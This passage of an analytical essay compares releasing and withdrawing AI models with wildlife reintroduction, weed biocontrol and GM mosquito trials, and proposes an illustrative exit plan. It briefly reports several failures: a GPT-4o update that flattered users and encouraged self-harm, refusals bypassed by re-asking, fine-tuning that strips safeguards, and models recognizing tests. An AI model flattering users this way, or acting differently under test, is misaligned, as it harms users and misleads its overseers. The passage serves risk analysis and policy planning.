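The agency must also decide whether the population is essential, meaning its loss would appreciably reduce the species' chance of surviving in the wild. As of July 2023, no agency had designated one as essential. The Service designated the red wolves as nonessential because it considered the species fully protected at six captive sites. Other federal agencies usually have to hold only informal talks about projects that might harm a nonessential population, and the resulting advice does not bind them. Stronger duties apply in national parks and wildlife refuges.

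In return for this flexibility, the agency must first consult state agencies and affected landowners, take public comments and publish a rule. The rule must include a way to identify the population, any measures to contain it, and a process for periodically checking whether the population is helping the species. People can challenge the agency in court if they think it has broken the law.

AI has no such status, but a developer could adopt the idea voluntarily. It could call a new model nonessential for its first six months, keep the previous model running, and tell customers not to build anything on the new model that they could not move back to the old one. The label would have to be true. If the developer shut down the old model on launch day, the new one would become essential to customers despite the label.

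### A slow withdrawal in North Carolina

The Service's other red wolf project shows what can happen when an agency backs away from a release without deciding to end it. In 1987 it released four captive-bred pairs on the coast of North Carolina. By 2007 nearly 130 wolves lived in the wild, and the Service called the project a "remarkable success". Staff placed captive-born pups in wild dens. They also sterilized coyotes and left them to hold territories until wolves could take over, which kept the two species from interbreeding.

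As the wolves spread onto private land, some landowners wanted them gone. Under guidelines from 1999, staff were to respond within 48 hours if a wolf had damaged property or lost its fear of people. Removing other wolves had a lower priority. In February 2014, the Service authorized a landowner to kill wolves that its staff could not catch, the first time it had used that provision. By the end of that October, it had received 405 requests for removal. When staff followed up, they found that many people who signed the requests had thought they were petitions about coyote hunting. Others had no wolves on their land or did not mind them.

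In 2015 the Service stopped releasing wolves while it reviewed the program. It also stopped placing pups in dens and sterilizing coyotes. That June, with the Service's permission, a landowner killed a six-year-old mother wolf that had caused no known trouble. Conservation groups sued. One of them, Defenders of Wildlife, says that in June 2018 the Service tried to avoid a ruling by proposing to confine the wild wolves to one refuge and a bombing range.

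The groups won that November in *Red Wolf Coalition v. U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service* (2018). The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of North Carolina ruled that any one of the changes might have been within the Service's discretion, but that together they broke its legal duty to help the species recover. The court barred the Service from capturing or killing wolves, or letting landowners do so, unless it first showed that those wolves threatened people, livestock or pets.

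The judge also noted that the population had fallen from more than 100 to about 50 between 2013 and 2015, and that the Service had offered no other explanation. This part of the argument is weaker than it looks because, by the court's own account, shootings and coyotes had been reducing the population since 2006, and the releases and coyote sterilizations stopped only in 2015, when most of that fall had probably happened. The later decline is better evidence. Defenders of Wildlife's *Court action leads to renewed USFWS releases of rare wolves* reports that no pups were born in the wild between 2019 and 2021, and that as few as seven wolves remained by 2020. After a second lawsuit, a court ordered the Service to plan new releases, according to The Wildlife Society's *Federal court orders release of captive red wolves into the wild*.

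The population has since begun to recover. Miles (2026) reports in *Why the red wolf ‘baby boom’ is no accident* that four families had 23 pups in the spring of 2026. In August the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service (2026) estimated that 22 or 23 older wolves and 14 or 15 pups were living in the wild, and 295 wolves in captivity.

This recovery is an argument against strict exit rules. A rule that ended the project whenever fewer than 20 wolves remained would have ended it in 2020, and there would be no wild red wolves now. But by then the Service had stopped doing several things that had sustained the population, so the low count was weak evidence of whether the site could support wolves. An exit rule should therefore count failures only while the team is carrying out its plan, and a team that wants to abandon the plan should have to say so and justify it.

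The Service ended the release in the Smokies by announcing a decision, giving reasons and collecting the wolves. In North Carolina, where the species and legal status were the same, it left the wolves in place and withdrew much of their support. An AI developer would make a similar mistake if it kept an aging model available but moved the people who monitored it to other work.

### Switching off a hosted model

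A developer can start reversing an update within days. OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o, then the main model in its chatbot ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025 and began restoring the previous version three days later. Casper and colleagues recount that outside evaluation had found the updated model excessively flattering and found that it encouraged self-harm. OpenAI later acknowledged that some of its own testers had thought the model seemed slightly off before the release, but the company went ahead because its other tests and a trial with a small number of users looked good.

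The reversal was easy partly because people had used the update for only a few days, and OpenAI could give them back a version they already knew. Withdrawing GPT-4o was much harder. OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT's menu on 7 August 2025, when it launched GPT-5. Many users protested, including some who had built their work around the older model and others who described it as a friend. Within about a day, OpenAI promised to restore it for paying customers. OpenAI retired the model from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, with about two weeks' notice. OpenAI said only 0.1% of users still chose it on a given day, but that was probably hundreds of thousands of people, and some protested again.

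This attachment creates a problem that doesn't arise with red wolves. A model that flatters people may harm them, and they may want to keep it because it flatters them. The worse the flattery is, the harder the model could be to withdraw. Protests therefore show that people will lose something they value, but they are poor evidence that the model is good for them. A developer still has to take the loss seriously, because some people may be in real distress when the model is withdrawn.

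Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026 and took them offline three days later to comply with a Trump administration directive that barred foreign nationals from using them, according to the Associated Press article *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026). The suspension lasted until 30 June.

The directive concerned foreign nationals, but American customers lost access too. Anthropic probably had no reliable way to check the nationality of everyone who used the models, including employees of its business customers. A developer that can't tell which users a government order covers may have to cut off all of them.

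After access to Mythos 5 was suspended, Anthropic posted a notice apologizing to customers and promising to restore access as soon as possible. It later announced that the government had lifted the export controls and that "a set of US organizations" had regained access. Project Glasswing had members in more than 15 countries, so some of the organizations using Mythos to find flaws in their software presumably had to wait longer. For them, the suspension created a security risk because attackers could keep working in the meantime.

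It also affected what customers had paid for. Anthropic had included Fable 5 in its subscriptions only until 22 June, so unless it extended the offer, subscribers had the model for about three of those 13 days. Whether the government was right to intervene depends on what it knew about the danger, but either way, a developer needs a plan for being forced to withdraw a model.

These cases suggest that withdrawing a hosted model is fairly easy technically, though a developer should still test it. In robot simulations by Qin and colleagues, returning to the old version did not always work, and one of their checks before an upgrade is whether recovery will still work afterward. An AI developer could test this by moving a small share of traffic back to the old model every few months. Otherwise it might discover during an emergency that customers' software no longer works with the old version.

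Switching off a model does not undo what people have already done with it. A criminal keeps the attack tool that the model helped write, and a competitor keeps any model it trained on the original model's answers. A quick shutdown limits further harm, so its value depends on how much harm has already happened.

### Weights that nobody can recall

OpenAI has also published the weights of its gpt-oss-120b model. When Casper and colleagues wrote about it, people were downloading it from Hugging Face more than 3 million times a month. OpenAI could stop distributing it and ask others to do the same, which would make the model harder to find. But it has no reliable way to stop people from using and sharing the copies they already have.

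Even very good cooperation would not be enough to remove every copy. Suppose each person with a copy has a 99.9% chance of deleting it on request. With 1,000 people, the chance that every copy disappears is about 37%. With 10,000, it is about 0.005%. One remaining copy is enough to start again, unlike a single surviving wolf, which cannot found a population. In the removal formula, R is effectively zero once the file is public, so no alarm can come early enough to reverse the release.

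The Service could also wait for its missing wolves to die, but a lost copy of a model works as well after 20 years as on the first day. It may matter less by then, because people will have better models and stronger defenses.

People also alter the copies. They have trained thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable safeguards, according to Casper and colleagues, and modified image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic images of child sexual abuse. Deleting the original file would not affect these versions. The developer can publish a warning, help potential victims defend themselves and release a safer replacement, but people who want the dangerous version have no reason to switch. Conservationists face much the same problem with an invasive species they can no longer remove.

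Open weights are also attractive because they can't be recalled. If GPT-4o's admirers had owned copies, nobody could have taken it away from them, and a foreign company running an open-weight model would not have lost it in June 2026. Researchers can also repeat an experiment years later on exactly the same model. These benefits may well outweigh the ability to withdraw a model that could do only modest harm. But if a model might help someone build a biological weapon, the developer has to settle the question of withdrawal before it publishes the weights.

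### A one-page exit plan

The plan below is for an invented hosted model, Model B, that is replacing Model A. The developer has enough spare computers to move 2 million users back to Model A. All the numbers are illustrative.

| Trigger | Action | Time limit | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| A confirmed serious harm that the safeguards should have prevented | Switch off the feature involved, or all of Model B if that is impossible | 1 hour | The safety officer on duty, alone |
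| A serious fault with no confirmed harm yet | Stop adding users, and return everyone to Model A if the fault remains | 14 days to fix it | The safety committee |
| Model B performs no better than Model A on the tasks that justified its release | End the release | 90 days to improve | The chief executive, with published reasons |
| A government order | Withdraw access from the people the order covers | As the order requires | The chief executive, with legal advice |

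The chief executive may not reverse an emergency stop for 72 hours. After that, Model B can return only if an outside reviewer agrees in writing that the developer has fixed the cause. If the safety officer stops the model in good faith and turns out to be wrong, the company may not punish her for it.

The developer owes its users the following:

- Model A stays available until six months after the last expansion of Model B.
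- Users get 90 days' notice before a planned retirement. After an emergency stop, they get an explanation within an hour and an update every day.
- They can download their conversations and saved work for a year.
- Customers get refunds for the days they lose.
- Hospitals and other critical services get a named contact and help with moving to another model.

Within 30 days of any exit, the developer publishes an account of what happened, though it may have to delay publishing details that would help an attacker. It also keeps its usage records for a year and continues to accept reports of harm.

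The most expensive promise is to keep spare capacity for Model A, since those computers could otherwise be earning money. A company short of computing power will be tempted to reduce that capacity as soon as Model B seems to be working. It could safely do this only if it also reduced the number of people allowed to use Model B.

The plan also limits how fast Model B can grow. Model A can take back 2 million users, and a serious fault can remain open for 14 days while staff try to fix it. Suppose monitoring would probably reveal such a fault by the time Model B has 1 million users. If the developer wants Model A to have room for everyone even when the order to stop adding users comes late, it should not let Model B's users double more often than every two weeks. If the marketing department expects them to double every week, Model B could reach 4 million users in those 14 days, so the developer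 needs either 4 million places on Model A or a waiting list.

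## Where does the comparison break, and is another kind of release a better model?

Releasing foreign insects against weeds, or genetically modified mosquitoes against malaria, is probably a better model for AI developers than reintroducing wildlife. A reintroduced animal's species once lived at the release site and the usual worry is that the animal will die, whereas a new AI model has no former home and the usual worry is that it will hurt somebody. The biologists who release these insects have little experience with competitors or criminals, though.

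### No former home

When biologists return beavers to a river, they know that the local fish, trees and predators once lived alongside beavers. Developers know nothing comparable about a new AI model, so IUCN's rules for releasing species outside their indigenous range are a better fit than its rules for reintroductions.

Those rules shift the burden of proof to the planners. IUCN wants high confidence in how the organisms will perform, and planners who can't reliably show that the risk is low should look for another solution. To meet this standard, a developer would need more than the absence of any sign of danger. It would need positive evidence, such as skilled testers failing to cause harm with the same tools that customers will have.

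A developer could answer that its previous model supplies a kind of indigenous range, because the public already uses that model and criminals have already tried to misuse it. Releasing a slightly faster version would then resemble reinforcement of an existing population. This comparison seems right for small updates, but not for a model that can do something no public model could do before. The developer should also compare each new model with a fixed older one, because ten small updates can add up to a large change.

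A species' former home is also weaker evidence of suitable habitat than it seems, because the environment keeps changing after the species disappears. Animals that return after a century may find new predators, diseases and roads.

### Harm to others

Most reintroduction statistics measure whether the animals survived, so a developer can't apply them directly to AI releases. For example, a population has a better start with a few dozen founders than with five, but giving more people a dangerous model at the start exposes more people to harm.

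Some introduced species are a problem because they thrive. A foreign toad that survives, breeds and spreads across a continent would meet most reviewers' criteria for a successful translocation. Reviewers who judged AI releases by their number of users would make the same mistake of treating spread as success.

Reintroduced animals can also harm others. Wolves kill sheep, and translocated animals can carry disease. IUCN's list of possible ecological effects includes competition, hybridization, and changes in soil, water and fire. The procedure therefore covers harm to others, and its advice to collect a baseline and write an exit strategy applies whoever is at risk. Reintroduction lacks a good count of how often such harm happens, but biological control has one, at least for weeds.

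### Commercial purpose

IUCN does not count commercial releases or biological control as conservation, but its procedure can still be useful for commercial releases. It notes that releasing animals for hunting or sale may carry exactly the risks its guidelines cover. A sick deer spreads disease whether a hunter or a conservationist released it. Game species in the 1989 survey also did better than threatened ones, so a release can work well without a conservation purpose.

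A commercial purpose makes it harder to trust the developer when it weighs benefits against risks. Suppose a release would earn the developer $50 million, give its users $100 million in benefits and cause other people $200 million in expected harm. The developer would still gain $50 million, even though the expected net loss to society would be $50 million. Conservation teams have their own biases, but they aren't paid more for each additional wolf.

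Builders who want to clear a site have a similar conflict of interest. They often promise to move its animals elsewhere, and count the future benefit against the damage they are about to do. IUCN calls for "great caution" with such promises because translocations often fall short. The same caution should apply when an AI company justifies a present danger by the diseases its later models might cure.

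### Copying and speed

In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty software update that crashed 8.5 million machines. The company withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but recovery took days, as Hilf recounts in the GeekWire essay on AI as an environment. A released herd takes years to grow, which gives managers time to notice problems, whereas software can reach millions of machines before anyone can respond to the first complaint.

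Copies of a model also fail together. Hilf describes three AI agents built on the same model as "one dependency wearing three hats". For introductions outside the indigenous range, IUCN suggests planners might mix founders from several populations, so that at least some do well in unfamiliar conditions. A developer can't get this protection by running more copies of one model.

Developers also replace their models quickly. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 and Fable 5.1 on 1 September, and by early December Fable 5.2 had become the leading public model. Each version is in some respects a new organism, and anyone monitoring it has a few months before the next one arrives, whereas British conservationists monitored the red kite for thirty years. IUCN lets planners use data from close relatives when they have none for the species itself. Similarly, some of what a developer learns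 about Fable 5 will apply to 5.1, but the developer still has to check which parts.

Speed also has an advantage, though. An engineer can send an update to 1% of machines and learn something within an hour, much sooner than a biologist could after releasing wolves. After the crash, CrowdStrike promised to stage updates of that kind. Fast copying is therefore a reason to stage releases, but the limits should take effect automatically because a committee that meets weekly would act too late.

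### Rivals and the useful length of a stage

Conservationists occasionally have to deal with people who won't wait for permission. By 2014, beavers that nobody had a license to release were breeding on the River Otter in Devon, England. The government planned to remove them, then allowed a five-year trial, and in 2020 let them stay. AI developers constantly face competitors and have much less time to respond.

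One measure of how much time they have is how long an open-weight model takes to match a hosted one. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated that on 3 December the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. Fable 5.1 had been the first public hosted model to reach the same score on an index of benchmark results, on 1 September. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

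For planning a stage, the more useful number in the same data is the 64 days between the release of Fable 5.1 and the release of K3.1 Pro's weights on 4 November. A developer that wanted to keep abilities like Fable 5.1's away from the public would have had about nine weeks before anyone could download a model with an equal overall score. The remaining 29 days are the time since Kimi's release. Raschka's other examples range from 71 days for Llama 3.1 to 130 for DeepSeek-R1 and 175 for Ergo. He also notes that companies may have reached these scores earlier with private models.

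Open-weight models seem to lag further behind the frontier in hacking than in overall ability. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, by Barry at the research group Epoch AI, put the hacking gap at six to seven months in October 2026 and identified GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, as the best open-weight model for such work. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an average gap of four months in overall ability, from May. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) runs its own hacking tests, and its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found a gap of four to seven months in July, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

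| Source | Date in 2026 | Ability | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | May | Overall | 4 months |
| AISI | July | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | October | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | December | Overall | 3 months |

These sources use different tests, so the table does not show a trend. AISI's range also depends on task length. On 70 short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 matched a hosted model from four months earlier. On a simulated 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, it did only as well as a model from seven months earlier.

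A release stage can keep an ability from attackers only until they can get it elsewhere. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. If open-weight models had taken six to seven months to match it, the protection from restricting it would have ended between early October and early November. AISI cautions that past gaps don't predict how soon open-weight models will match a jump as large as Mythos Preview's.

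This leaves little slack. If, for example, maintainers needed ten weeks to fix the worst flaws and hospitals needed another twelve to install the fixes, everyone would finish six weeks early with a 28-week gap, but a 17-week gap would leave the hospitals exposed for five weeks. A single flaw can also become dangerous much sooner. Epoch AI reported in late October that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes that were public but had not yet reached Firefox users into working attacks, at roughly $1,000 for each of six releases.

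In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) argued in June that the catch-up had already made restrictions on such models pointless. This was premature, because the best open-weight model AISI tested that summer only matched hosted models from before Mythos Preview, so defenders still had some time. But he was right about the trend, and a developer that restricts hacking ability for two years will mostly restrict people who follow rules.

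Competition doesn't put the same limit on a stage that a developer uses to find faults in its own model. A fault that makes the model delete a customer's files is worth finding even if ten rivals have similar models. But a developer that delays loses customers, and some competitors have reasons to skip the hosted stage almost entirely. Krywko (2026), in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, describes how Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 17 July and stopped taking new subscribers three days later because it had run short of computing capacity. It planned to publish the weights by 27 July, which would let other organizations run the model on their own machines. Anthropic had responded to its own capacity worries by planning to charge more for Fable 5. The same shortage can push one company to slow its release and another to publish its weights, which it can never undo.

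### People who attack the model

People can fine-tune away an open-weight model's safeguards after its release, whereas the poachers who captured Oman's oryx could not turn them into a different animal. Casper and colleagues conclude that developers can only make removing the safeguards slow and expensive. Several people in different countries may modify a model in turn, and if one of them plants a hidden fault, it may be hard to establish who was responsible.

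Some open-weight models need little modification before they will attempt harmful tasks. GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking or risky biology tasks that the nonprofit SaferAI set it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. DeepSeek's V4-Pro sometimes refused AISI's hacking tasks, but the testers got past the refusals by asking again.

Past failure rates are also a poor guide to future ones because attackers, unlike droughts, learn from earlier attempts. Suppose a safeguard fails on one request in ten million. Ordinary users will rarely encounter the failure, and monitoring results will look excellent. But if an attacker finds wording that works and posts it online, the safeguard will fail for nearly everyone who copies it.

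Conservationists have human opponents too, and respond with patrols, prosecutions and payments to landowners. A developer can similarly close accounts and report criminals. But a developer would learn more from a bank's fraud department than from a zoologist about defending against people who study a system and adapt to it. The AI model may add to the difficulty by recognizing when someone is testing it.

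### Biological control

Biological control means releasing a pest's natural enemy to reduce the pest. The enemy usually comes from abroad, and the aim is for it to spread and sustain itself. People have used the method against weeds since at least 1863, when prickly pear was the target in India.

Researchers start by collecting insects that eat the weed in its native region. They import a few into quarantine and test their host range, meaning the plants they can feed and breed on. They usually begin with the weed's closest relatives, then move on to more distant plants and local crops. In a no-choice test, the insect gets only one kind of plant and must eat it or starve. In a choice test, it gets the weed as well. If it keeps to the weed, the researchers ask the government for permission to release it, though they can't rely on removing it later.

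Species released to control weeds have a good safety record. Suckling and Sforza (2014), in *What Magnitude Are Observed Non-Target Impacts from Weed Biocontrol?*, counted 512 species released up to May 2012. They found no recorded damage to other plants from 469 of them. Another 33 had minimal effects and six had minor ones, with no lasting decline in the plants. Four, or 0.8%, significantly harmed a population of another plant.

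If those 512 are typical of future releases, the 95% interval for the rate of significant harm runs from about 0.2% to 2%. Even at 0.8%, a hundred releases would have a 54% chance of including at least one that causes significant harm. The true rate may also be higher, because "no recorded damage" includes cases where nobody looked. Suckling and Sforza think people would probably have noticed a serious decline. That is plausible for a cactus in Florida, but less so for an obscure herb in a country with few botanists.

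AI developers can learn more from the failures than from the average outcome. In 1969 researchers released a weevil in North America to control thistles that were spoiling rangeland. Their tests had correctly shown that it was safe for crops, but it went on to attack native thistles, which few people at the time thought worth protecting. The researchers had decided in advance which plants mattered.

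The cactus moth was released in Australia to control prickly pear, which it destroyed over a vast area in the 1920s and 1930s. Australia has no native cacti, so the moth had little else to attack. In the 1950s people took it to Caribbean islands that did have native cacti, some of which they regarded as weeds. It later reached Florida, perhaps in shipments of plants or on its own, and now threatens at least one rare cactus there with extinction. Suckling and Sforza think it is likely to attack many of about 87 native cactus species. The moth behaved the same way in both places, but its safety record in Australia was poor evidence of what it would do where cacti are native. An AI model's safety record with accountants could mislead a hospital in the same way.

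The cane toad is the most famous failure, but the weed figures exclude it because it was released to control beetles. In 1935 Australian sugar scientists brought about 100 toads from Hawaii to Queensland, bred them and released the young. The toads did little to control the beetles, whose adults feed high on the cane and whose grubs live underground. They ate almost everything else they could swallow, and their poison killed native predators that tried to eat them. The entomologist Walter Froggatt had warned of the danger, and the federal government briefly stopped the releases, but they resumed in 1936. The toads have since spread across northern Australia.

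A general-purpose AI model is much more like the cane toad than like a weevil that feeds on a single plant. Regulators approve insects for biological control because they can do only one thing. Most flagship models would fail the host-range test, since customers pay for them to do thousands of things.

Developers can narrow a model's range somewhat by removing dangerous material from its training data. Casper and colleagues cite experiments in which this greatly reduced models' knowledge of biological threats, although one attempt with OpenAI's gpt-oss did not work. Removing a whole field of science seems to have a more lasting effect than training a model to refuse. It is unclear whether this could work for hacking, since attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge.

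Biological control agents have sometimes spread before regulators approved them. Australian scientists were testing a rabbit virus on Wardang Island in 1995 when it escaped to the mainland, before the government had approved its release. Two years later, New Zealand refused to import the virus. Farmers smuggled it in anyway, prepared it in kitchen blenders and spread it, and the government then legalized its use. A regulator deciding whether to allow the release of open weights faces a similar problem, because one person with a copy can publish them without approval.

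### Genetically modified mosquitoes

Trials of modified mosquitoes look more like staged AI release than anything else biologists do. WHO's *Guidance framework for testing genetically modified mosquitoes* (2021) covers efficacy, safety, ethics and regulation, and considers each of them at every phase of testing. The World Health Organization (WHO) recommends four phases:

1. Researchers study the mosquitoes in the laboratory, including in cages.
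2. They run confined trials under more natural conditions, such as in large outdoor cages or at small, isolated sites.
3. They release mosquitoes openly in places with different patterns of disease and measure whether fewer people become infected.
4. Health authorities use the mosquitoes routinely and keep monitoring whether they remain safe and effective.

Each move forward depends on satisfactory evidence of both safety and efficacy, as Sri Lanka's *Draft Guidelines for testing of GM mosquitoes* (2020) explain. Researchers can also go backward. They may have to repeat any of the first three phases until the mosquitoes qualify for the next one, according to GeneConvene's *What is the WHO recommended phased testing pathway for genetically modified mosquitoes?*

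In the third phase, WHO also separates studies of the insects from studies of human infection. A release could reduce the number of mosquitoes without reducing malaria, for example if the survivors still bite enough people to keep the disease going. A developer that counts blocked requests is doing the equivalent of the insect studies, and would have to count victims to find out whether its safeguards reduce fraud.

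Researchers have also staged releases of genetically modified mosquitoes by how long the modification lasts. They began with sterile males, which don't bite and leave no descendants. Alliance for Science's *WHO issues new guidelines for GM mosquito R&D* (2021) describes one very small release of this kind in Burkina Faso by the research alliance Target Malaria. In Brazil and the United States, the company Oxitec went further and released fertile males, whose effect lasts somewhat longer but eventually disappears. In August 2025, Burkina Faso's government ordered Target Malaria to stop its work in the country.

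A gene drive is much harder to stage. An ordinary gene passes to about half of an animal's offspring. A gene drive copies itself onto the matching chromosome, so that nearly all the offspring inherit it. Suppose the copying always works, the drive does the mosquitoes no harm and they mate at random. If the drive makes up a fraction q of the gene copies in one generation, its fraction in the next is

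q′ = q² + 2q(1 − q) = 1 − (1 − q)²

The q² term comes from mosquitoes that inherited two copies of the drive, and 2q(1 − q) from those that inherited one and converted the other. After t generations, starting from q₀, the fraction is

1 − (1 − q₀)^(2^t)

A drive that starts at 1% reaches about 27% after five generations and 92% after eight. An ordinary gene with no effect on survival would stay at around 1%. Real drives spread less effectively because copying sometimes fails and mosquitoes can evolve resistance, but a small trial could still turn into a full release.

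The confined trial and the open release are then no longer separate steps. The 2014 first edition of WHO's *Guidance framework for testing of genetically modified mosquitoes* advised researchers to begin testing gene drives under physical confinement. The main decision has to come after that work and before any mosquito can reach the wild, much as it does for a weed-eating insect. By 2021 nobody had tested a gene-drive mosquito in the field.

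Some gene drives spread only if they start above a threshold frequency. If a few mosquitoes carrying such a drive escaped, the drive would die out, and managers could push an established one back below the threshold by releasing ordinary mosquitoes. Other drives can spread from very small numbers. Publishing a model's weights is like releasing one of these low-threshold drives, because a single copy is enough for the model to spread. A hosted model whose access expires unless the developer renews it is closer to Oxitec's males.

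WHO also wants decision-makers to count the risks of not releasing anything. People keep dying of malaria, and spraying broad-spectrum insecticides harms the environment. Suckling and Sforza make the same point about weeds, which keep spreading while regulators deliberate, and they note that laboratory tests have sometimes exaggerated the danger from insects that later proved safe. An AI developer can fairly ask that the risks of withholding a model be counted too, provided it counts only the benefits the new model adds beyond those of existing models.

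### Which model fits best

The table sets the three kinds of release beside AI. The AI column and the judgments about evidence are inferences.

| | Reintroduction | Biological control | Modified mosquitoes | AI release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversible? | Mainly while the population is small | Rarely, once the species spreads | Yes for sterile males, perhaps never for some gene drives | Yes for hosted access, no for published weights |
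| Purpose | To help a species or ecosystem | To reduce a pest | To reduce human disease | Mostly commercial |
| Who decides? | The project team and a licensing agency | Government regulators | National regulators, after consulting the public | The developer, sometimes with a government |
| Evidence | Many cases, often self-graded or missing | A long count of harm to other plants, weaker on subtle effects | Careful plans but few open releases | Company reports and no full count |

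The phased release of mosquitoes is the best fit for a hosted model. The phases start with sterile or self-limiting insects, require evidence before each step and allow researchers to go back. Biological control is a better guide to publishing weights, since the decision comes before release and nobody expects to undo the release. Reintroduction remains the best source on long-term monitoring and on ending a failed project. None of the three would have helped much with the nine weeks between Fable 5.1 and K3.1 Pro.

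### Deciding without a precedent

All of these fields rely on experience, and a new kind of model may behave in ways that no earlier one did. IUCN revised its guidelines partly because it expected "ecological surprises", in which past solutions might no longer be adequate. It also says that its risk assessments suit single, well-studied species and do not fully apply to groups of species or to poorly known ones. Both limits affect an AI developer releasing a new, poorly understood agent that will deal with other companies' agents.

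IUCN recommends structured decision-making for hard cases. Planners list the possible outcomes, estimate how likely each is and state how much they value it, so that everyone can see the logic, the value judgments and the gaps in knowledge. The values can change the decision even when the forecast is good. In IUCN's example, an introduction would probably succeed and probably do little damage, but it might still be wrong if people highly value the ecosystem as it is. A school could likewise turn down a reliable AI tutor because it values how its pupils learn now.

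The method also shows when uncertainty matters. Suppose publishing a model's weights, instead of only hosting it, would bring $200 million in extra benefits but also allow a kind of attack that would cost $10 billion. Publishing is worthwhile only if the chance of the attack is below 2%. If experts' estimates run from 0.1% to 5%, the decision depends on a probability that nobody knows, and IUCN's advice in such a case is to prefer another option. The developer can keep hosting the model while it looks for better evidence. If the attack would cost only $1 billion, publishing is worthwhile at any probability below 20%, so the experts' disagreement doesn't affect the decision.

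This works only for outcomes that somebody thought to list. For others, preparing for failure may be better than trying to predict it. Hilf proposes that before a model enters a critical system, the operator should be required to prove that the system can still function without it. A hospital could test this by switching the model off for a day.
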